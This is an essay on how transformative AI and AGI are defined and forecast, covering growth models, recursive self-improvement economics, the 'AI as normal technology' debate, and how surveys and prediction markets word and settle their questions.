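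Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be less demanding than AGI. An AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up discovery as much as the Scientific Revolution did, and still be very bad at most things people do. But the effect has to be extremely large. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser wrote that readers kept missing this, and blamed the popular phrase "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. To show the difference, he charted six measures across recorded history: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, the energy people capture, the capacity to make war, and the share of people living in democracies. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two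 world wars, or what people call the second and third industrial revolutions, which brought electricity and computers.

By this standard, AI as important as electricity would not be transformative. But this comparison understates electricity's importance, since electricity, vaccines and engines are part of the reason the curves have kept rising for two centuries. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no agreement among historians that any single technology had ever caused a change of this size by itself. They suggest AI might be an exception because it is a general method that produces many technologies, such as language processing and robotics.

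In 2021 Karnofsky focused on the possibility of AI that could do essentially all the human work involved in advancing science and technology. He called it PASTA, for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". Because economies find new ways to grow through research, machines that do research could speed up everything else, including research into better machines.

### Whether it happens on a date

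Historians usually date the industrial revolution from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century, but people living through it had no agreed name for it. Arnold Toynbee's lectures popularized the English term in the 1880s. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam added little to British productivity growth before 1830. An observer in 1800 who relied on productivity figures would have concluded that steam had changed very little.

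Karnofsky's short definition has the same difficulty, because nobody can be sure what a technology has precipitated until long afterwards. Muehlhauser dealt with this by separating the effect from the moment when it becomes unavoidable. When his foundation gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, he explained, it meant that the impact might by then be more or less locked in, though not necessarily fully visible. That may be the right concern for a foundation, but an outsider can hardly check it, since two people could disagree in 2036 about what was already inevitable. Claims that AI has reached one of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels are even harder to refute, because the levels include any AI with the *potential* for such change.

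Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks looking for a date is a mistake. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argued that no milestone a company could reach in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work, because people would still have to adapt products, habits and laws. He and his colleague Sayash Kapoor had earlier claimed that people might not know whether anyone had built AGI even after the fact.

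Transformation is probably a process, but parts of it can be dated. A test could show in a given month that AI can do most of the tasks people did in 2016 at the same cost as a human, even if companies then took twenty years to use it. Statisticians would also record the first year that world output grew by more than 10%, although they would revise the figure. Anyone who announces "the transformation" should say which of these they mean, because decades could separate them.

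### Growth in numbers

If *g* is the yearly growth rate, an economy doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years | Where it has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | About 350 years | 1.02 times | The world from 1000 to 1820, roughly |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.34 times | The world in recent decades, roughly |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.6 times | China in its boom decades |
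| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times | Nowhere for long |

Growth of 3% is about fifteen times faster than growth of 0.2%, so a further tenfold rise, to 30%, is a natural way to turn "comparable to the industrial revolution" into a number. But that rise would be much more abrupt than the industrial revolution was. British output per person grew by well under 1% a year for most of that period, and the world took more than a century to get from one row of the table to the next. A threshold of 30% growth would therefore exclude the industrial revolution itself.

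GDP growth may also not reflect changes that don't pass through markets. Nuclear weapons, for example, had little effect on GDP. A government that used AI to watch every citizen might lock itself in power while its economy grew at 3%, and that could meet Karnofsky's third description.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Critics of AI often cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate of a gain of less than 1% over ten years, which implies that the economy will stay on the 3% row. He multiplied the share of the economy affected by the average saving, a method based on a result in economics called Hulten's theorem. For the share, he took from earlier research that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy. A study of computer vision suggested that firms could profitably automate about 23% of that work within ten years, which gives 4.6% of the economy. For the saving, workers in experiments with early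 chatbots saved about 27% of labour costs on average. Labour is a little over half of the cost of the tasks concerned, so the total saving is about 14%.

Both figures look dated, since the 23% comes from software that analyzes images and the 27% from early chatbots, while agents now do whole programming jobs. But updating them would not lead to explosive growth, however capable AI became. If AI halved the cost of everything the economy produces, output would double, which is growth of about 7% a year over ten years. For task savings to raise output by 30% a year for a decade, leaving aside extra investment, the cost of everything would have to fall by about 93%.

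Explosive growth has to come from something the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but omits the most important channels. Its main example is research. If more fields could make discoveries with large amounts of computing, it argues, that alone might double productivity growth. The criticism is fair to Acemoglu's broad claims, but the published version of *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) does state the condition that AI works by saving costs on tasks. Accepting his figure therefore means accepting that AI will not do much to speed up research, which his critics dispute.

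### Machines that improve machines

The models of explosive growth start from an equation that economists use for research in general. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives the version for AI:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1 − *β*</sup> *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

*A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is the amount of research effort, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast the software improves. *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, as ten researchers rarely achieve ten times as much as one. *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of human researchers is fixed and *β* is above zero, the percentage growth rate of *A* gradually falls.

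Suppose AI does all the research. Better software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort rises in step with software quality, *E* = *kA*. The growth rate of *A* becomes *k*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>*λ* − *β*</sup>. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*, which economists call the returns to research effort. Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months. If *λ* = 1 and *β* = 1.5, *r* is about 0.67, and the next doublings take 17, 24 and 34 months, so progress keeps slowing. At *r* = 1, each doubling takes 12 months. If *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.67, *r* is about 1.5, and the next doublings take about 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. In this model, infinitely many doublings fit into less than five years from the start.

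No software can become infinitely good, and researchers who use this model take the infinity as the point where the model stops being valid. The equation doesn't predict how far progress would get before then, which is the important question. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The date passed with a little over 8 billion people alive and population growth below 1% a year. The curve had fit past growth well, but people began to have fewer children.

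For AI, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed there after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The paper's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also lists obstacles: experiments need chips, training needs data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. The evidence on chips is mixed. A shortage of computing is less of a problem if researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. If every test has to grow along with the models, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion.

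The oldest argument in this debate is about tasks that resist automation. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 80 days of it instantly. The project now takes 20 days, which is five times faster, but further improvement at the same tasks adds nothing. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, found that automating research could in principle produce a growth singularity, but that the parts of the economy that are hard to improve would hold growth back. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Charles Jones has made the same point about "weak links", while a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues allows a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In the example, AI would have to keep taking over parts of the remaining 20 days before its advantage on the other 80 ran out. Chan and colleagues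 acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they matter, so theory alone can't settle the debate.

### Looking for an approaching singularity

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, worked out how such an acceleration would appear in official statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a working paper in 2015 and a journal article in 2021, he assumed that computers and software could become a close substitute for human labour. Companies would then use more of them as they got cheaper, and the owners of capital would receive a rising share of national income. Growth would speed up because an economy can use its output to make more machines but not more workers. So he checked whether productivity growth was accelerating, capital's share of income was rising, capital was growing faster than output, and computers and software were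 becoming a larger part of capital.

Most of his tests came out negative, and the few positive ones showed trends so slow that the singularity would be around a century away. For example, if capital's share of income starts at 40% and rises by half a percentage point a year, it takes 120 years to reach 100%. The productivity test still looks negative in 2026, since Torsten Slok found no acceleration in productivity across the US economy.

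These tests are cheap, public and hard for an AI company to influence, but they can only detect a change after it reaches the wider economy. If AI speeds up research inside three or four companies, software could improve dramatically for a year or more before national accounts showed anything unusual. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a test within the companies, based on whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed fixed. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration.

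Their basic model has two feedback loops. In one, better algorithms directly make further improvements easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and the more capable AI finds improvements faster. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in the result when the cause rises by 1%. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, and progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct loop has a strength of 0.4, that 1% better algorithms make AI 0.8% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI speeds up discovery by 0.5%. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so progress would slow down without more people or chips. If the 0.5% rose to 0.9%, the total would be 1.12, and progress would accelerate.

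Using real estimates in the model, Cunningham and colleagues found that each extra unit of AI capability, on an index by Epoch AI, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to meet the condition. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, so the condition had not been met in September 2026, though they think the gain per unit has been rising lately. The 9% relies on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, which is weak evidence for such an important number.

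They also warn that acceleration could stay narrow. AI might become extremely good at making AI training more efficient, and do well on tests of AI research, without becoming much better at running a hospital or a building site. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, an intelligence explosion may not happen even if AI does all the research. I. J. Good, the British statistician who introduced the idea in 1965, thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

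The automation of AI research is still the best early sign of a transformative event proposed so far. Chan and colleagues expect it to come before most other automation because the work is digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own workflows best. They cite Anthropic's figures showing that the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The second figure is far more informative, because typing code was never the slow part of most research. Both figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days.

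### "AI as normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate pays too much attention to what happens in laboratories. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, through choices that people and institutions make, and that people can and should stay in control of it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

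Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the products companies build with it and the decision to adopt those products. People then have to learn to use the products well, and organisations and laws have to change. Better AI speeds up the first step and does much less for the rest. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. The guide adds that earlier technology has already sped up the easy parts of most work, so the parts that AI improves are often not the ones causing the delay.

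The original essay's evidence comes largely from tasks where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had collected about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as who will commit a crime or which child is at risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers can't let cars crash repeatedly to collect data. The essay also cites a survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

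In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did then. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. His case is a good reason to distrust forecasts that infer job numbers directly from what a machine can do.

#### The critics

The most detailed reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The same group published *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which automated AI research leads quickly to superintelligence. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, although the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but doctors can use ChatGPT without waiting. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions,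 and a survey in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In the *AI 2027* scenario, only AI companies, governments and armed forces have to adopt AI quickly for the world to change. AI companies face little regulation and already want to use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having a tool, or using it now and then, is not the same as reorganising work around it. Their guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing notes. About 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. They also note that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. The gap between 76% and 12% probably owes a lot to who was surveyed and what they were asked, so neither number deserves much weight. The evidence so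 far favours the slower view for the economy as a whole, but it favours the critics for AI companies, since Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% in five months was far faster than the spread of electricity.

The two camps also disagree about whether there is a limit to how fast machines can learn from the real world. The AI Futures Project observes that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It argues that if machines need decades, they are learning inefficiently, and that efficiency can improve. The comparison leaves out the sixteen years the teenager has already spent learning how objects and people move. But it is a good argument against assuming that machines must take two decades, and in Chollet's games Astra now learns some unfamiliar tasks in fewer moves than people need.

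Another weakness is that the theory is hard to disprove. In their guide, the pair concede that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. They also say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of it, since it predicts slow effects even when AI improves quickly. That is consistent, but it means only fast effects could count against the theory, and those might come too late to be a useful warning. The pair did make some testable predictions. They expect AI not to do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

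#### What both sides accept

The two teams then published a joint essay in Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both teams expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, because people can move to other tasks when a machine takes one over. They agree that the result won't be normal if anyone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, and that AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

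Most of the dispute is about whether strong AGI is coming soon. At the time, three members of the AI 2027 team had median forecasts for its arrival of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company can build it in a laboratory. They think it would need long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace.

Some of the teams' shared expectations have already been tested. Both thought AI might match human experts on most existing benchmarks, even ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. Astra matched them on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, using the harness that keeps its reasoning. Both teams also expected that AI would not be able to make new scientific discoveries independently by early 2029. Six months after the essay appeared, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. If mathematics counts as science, both teams were too cautious, including the one that had predicted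 faster progress. They may yet be right about laboratory science, where the agents' papers have fared badly.

#### The restatement of November 2026

In the latest version of their argument, which announces a new research organisation called STABL, Kapoor and colleagues describe advanced AI as "a transformative general-purpose technology". That puts it at the level of electricity in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's terms. Kapoor and colleagues still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They now place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat present institutions as fixed and try to fit AI around them.

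Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. An optimist expects AI to cure most diseases soon. A sceptic replies that the slow part is clinical trials, which take years, rather than finding drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic but ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for instance by allowing more testing by computer simulation. This improves on the 2025 essay because it treats the speed of adoption as something people can change. It also weakens the forecast that transformation will take decades, which now depends partly on whether reformers succeed.

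Their attitude to automated AI research has shifted too. In the 2025 guide they called it a side issue because outside obstacles would remain however good the software became, although they acknowledged in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved it. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, and he named this kind of self-improvement as one. Measuring progress toward automated AI research is now one of STABL's main research aims. A critic can fairly say that they have moved some way toward the AI Futures Project's position, though they still think current agents are far from doing open-ended research.

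### Bars met by December 2026

AI has probably cleared the lowest bar in programming. It writes a large share of new code at leading companies, and anyone can download capable open models, so it is hard to see how programming could go back to the way it worked in 2020. Mathematics may be next, since AI has settled problems that had been open for generations. Warfare and education, the fields Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention, would need their own evidence.

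Whether AI has reached the level of electricity depends on how the bar is worded. The definition requires only the potential for effects that broad, which few economists would now deny AI has, and more than a billion people use it every week. If the bar is an observed, economy-wide rise in productivity, AI hasn't met it. The extra 0.2 points a year that executives reported is too small to find in national statistics.

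None of Karnofsky's descriptions of transformative AI fits yet. The jobs description covers most of the world's work in 2016, including farming, building, cooking and care, while the best agent completes 41.3% of short freelance projects done at a computer. Meeting that description would require enormously better robots. AI could instead meet the alternative condition of doing work that earned over half of all wages, but it would still have to handle long, open-ended office jobs reliably. AI has done important mathematics, but Karnofsky asked for systems that could replace scientists at every stage of developing a technology that changes the world. Surveillance and autonomous weapons have not driven a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. World economic growth is not explosive, since it is nowhere near 10%, let alone 30%.

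Self-sustaining acceleration in AI research is the hardest to rule out. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% is an average over a period when the tools improved quickly, so the figure for the newest models could already be higher. To find out, they ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they split research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies could share all three without revealing how their models work.

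## Writing a forecast that can be settled

A standard such as "as important as the industrial revolution" is too vague to bet on, and forecasters who use it cannot learn from being wrong. To avoid this problem, forecasters write a resolution criterion in advance, which is a rule for settling the question. The rule must specify what to measure, what level counts as success, whose measurement to use, the deadline, and who decides doubtful cases.

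### A definition and a vote

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Every month it surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, which included a question about AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

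- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, judged against how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The wording prevents several disputes about whether the forecast has come true. A company can't count a model it keeps to itself. The comparison is with 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if people later work better with AI. The 90% applies to each occupation separately, so great programming can't make up for poor teaching. If a professional's work on a task costs $50, the system has to do it for no more than $250. The definition is also very strict, since a system that failed at court interpreting would not qualify however well it did everything else.

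Nobody could test a system on every task in hundreds of occupations, so the institute decided to settle the question by vote. It asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 80% and 2047.

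The experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%), rather than 50%, because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. The chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate answers.

In a footnote to the same post, the institute describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the best humans at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is stricter than the two-part definition in comparing the system with the best humans, but looser in having no cost limit and not requiring success in every occupation. The forecasts use the two-part definition, so anyone who quotes 2050 alongside the footnote's definition is applying the forecast to a different question.

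A vote lets people use common sense when a test no longer measures what its designers intended. But the panel of 2050 will be mostly different people, and the AI effect may lead them to require more than the written definition does. In an earlier tournament, the institute relied on a single judge, asking when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Some of the forecasts ran to 2100. A question that stays open that long needs a substitute judge, and one person is easier to sway than a majority.

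### The Technological Richter Scale

In the same survey, the institute asked panelists how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They spread their probabilities across the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society.

| Level by 2040 | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower (7 is a "technology of the decade") | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
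| 8, "technology of the century" | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, "technology of the millennium" | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, "technology of the epoch" | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The top row is what remains after subtracting the other three. Someone could use these numbers to report that experts think transformative AI by 2040 is likely or that they think it is unlikely, depending on the definition. Experts give a 70% chance if AI has to matter as much as electricity, but 35% if it has to matter as much as agriculture, which is close to Karnofsky's bar.

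The panel first answered this question in the summer of 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

The scale is better for recording opinions than for settling a bet, because its levels are based on examples. Electricity took decades to change most people's lives, and AI will still be new in 2040. A judge would have to decide whether to compare AI with electricity after twenty years or after a hundred, and the choice could change AI's level.

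### How wording changes the answer

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would match people, giving different respondents different versions of the question. One group gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other gave dates for "full automation of labor", reached when machines can do the same for every occupation. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives both definitions.

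The researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better should be able to do every occupation too. The 69-year gap is therefore mostly a matter of wording. Perhaps respondents pictured separate exercises when asked about tasks, and a whole surgeon or teacher when asked about occupations. One of the panel's researchers has replied that it is reasonable to doubt that the two definitions are equivalent, but that would hardly justify a gap of seven decades.

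AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance within a given number of years. According to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, such framing can move estimates by ten to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The questions are also easy to misread. In the same report, they write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, but the respondents gave dates for when occupations would become *automatable*.

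AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends dropping the single median. When it combined both questions, it found a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is harder to quote but represents the respondents' uncertainty far better, and it makes readers less likely to see a trend where there is none. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050. That is close to the panel's answer in 2026, but the agreement means little when the definitions differ.

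Even the same people can give inconsistent answers. After the 2022 tournament, 78 superforecasters filled in a follow-up survey, which Hadshar (2023) describes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* They gave a median 3.8% chance that world output would exceed its previous peak by 15% in some year before 2070, and a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070, so some of them contradicted themselves. One question used the term "transformative AI", and the other was a plain question about growth.

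The same group put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, where AGI meant cheap systems that could fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound change. Yet in the tournament itself, superforecasters had put the chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 at 20.5%. The choice of judge changed the forecast, perhaps because they expected Bostrom to be generous or because they thought less carefully about a name than about a description.

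Forecasts of rare events are especially sensitive to wording. In an earlier institute survey about human extinction by 2100, people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X" and were shown examples such as the odds of a lightning strike gave 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference.

### A loaded scenario and a misread percentage

In its first survey, the expert panel had to choose between three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In "slow progress", AI could do roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, plan and book a family holiday, and write a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Some household robots could make coffee. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to this scenario in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*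 (2025). The critic argued that someone who expected AI to stagnate had no suitable option, and that calling this scenario slow could raise everyone's expectations.

A researcher on the project replied that panelists were choosing the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached it. The critic was right that the scale should have had an option for little or no change. But the scenario was less extreme than the critic thought. In it, AI rarely solved difficult problems in new ways, and real AI passed that point in mathematics within a year, though the same isn't true of the robots. Because the scenario combines mathematics, songs and coffee into one answer, it gives no rule for judging the forecast if only some parts come true.

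The institute also misread its own results. It had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, so someone who thought 30% would choose "slow" should answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure. But the institute reported the average answer for "rapid progress" as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After the critic and a blogger called titotal explained the mistake, the institute revised its report, writing that experts expected 23% of panelists to choose that scenario. The AGI question of 2026 avoids the problem by asking for the probability of a majority.

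### Tests without a vote

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, tries to settle its AGI questions with specific tests. Its "weakly general AI" question requires one unified system to pass four:

- a Turing test of the kind that the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, required for its silver medal
- the Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, at the 75th percentile of students
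- the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, learned in less than 100 hours of play

In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick argued that AI had met all but the Atari test, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. But the rule requires one system to pass every test. A newer model could probably pass the written tests together, but someone has to run those tests on it. The Turing test is more doubtful, because GPT-4.5's best-known success came in five-minute games and Metaculus expects harder questioning.

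Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) was tied to a prize, which was a mistake. The question resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025 because the contest had stopped running. An AI could have become far better at conversation than any earlier winner without affecting the result. A forecast question that depends on an institution should name a fallback in case the institution closes.

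In an older snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the median date was 11 December 2026. It had moved to June 2028 by mid-2026, then to September 2027 later that year. Metaculus has not settled the question.

Its harder question, about the first "general AI", also remains open. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria. One system must be able to:

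- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it
- assemble a complex model car from written instructions, given a suitable robot body
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

The median date is 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the forecasts runs from March 2028 to October 2036. The question can be settled by a demonstration of such a system, a confident and credible statement from its developers that it meets the criteria, or a majority vote of a three-person committee. Accepting a developer's word is convenient but risky, because the developer gains from the answer. Greg Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era" would not qualify, because he made no claim about model cars or two-hour Turing tests.

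A system could pass all four tests without the ability they are supposed to indicate. The exam questions and programming problems date from around 2021, so a developer may well have trained on them, and a robot might assemble the car after practising on very similar kits. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that its creator would not call the winning system AGI. Only a handful of people had traded, so the 76% is little more than an opinion, but it is useful to check any criterion by considering whether the person who set it would call the winning system AGI.

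Growth questions avoid this because they measure the effect, often using Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year. In Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), forecasters gave a 58% chance that growth would reach 30% in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI. On a related question, forecasters' median date for the first year in which world output exceeds 130% of its previous peak was January 2055, with a 25% chance that it would come before December 2035. Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* puts the chance before 2035 at 25%, close to the Metaculus estimate.

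Comparing each year's output with the previous peak excludes recoveries from earlier losses. If a war cut world output by a quarter, returning to the old level would otherwise count as 33% growth, although the world would be no richer than before. A writer still has to specify which GDP statistics to use, because agencies revise them for years afterwards.

Metaculus users gave conflicting forecasts: one group expected growth of 25% in a year about three years after AGI, while a different group, answering another question, expected about 7% five years after AGI. Only 65 people answered the first question and 35 the second, and they may have pictured different kinds of AGI. A growth threshold is clear but slow to settle, so a forecaster who wants to know within a few years whether they were right needs a measure closer to the research itself.

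### Whether a company would fire its engineers

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, uses a milestone called the "Automated Coder", which is reached when the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This test covers the whole job, including unclear requests and half-finished code, and developers can't train an AI specifically to pass it, as they could with an exam. But no company will ever face that choice, so outsiders can't observe it. To settle the question, a forecaster would need other evidence, such as a confidential survey of a company's engineering managers.

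Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* why they stopped relying only on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete. They did not know what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI made engineers twice as fast in August 2026, that the gain (the speed multiple minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make engineers 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

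The result depends heavily on the starting point. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in April, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. A METR study had found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives about May 2029. The three authors combined several methods, and their medians in August were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

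In the spring, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's December 2025 model had moved the other way, putting full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. Revising often is not a fault in a forecaster, but critics should then judge the whole series of forecasts, not whichever one turned out best.

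### Forecasts that expired early

Many forecasts about AI have failed because the predicted event came long before the deadline. In the expert panel's survey of late 2025, the median expert expected scores of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and each was worth almost seven points. The question was too easy to satisfy by luck, although models soon scored higher.

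In the survey of April and May 2026, the panel's experts predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth the experts expected in eight months had happened in under three weeks. Because METR keeps adding tasks, a question like this should name the version of the task set that counts.

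Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the panel's forecasts and his own. He had predicted 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists' forecasts, but the best model reached 94% in September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. He thinks people misjudged the speed partly because they counted percentage points. On a test where progress is steady, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

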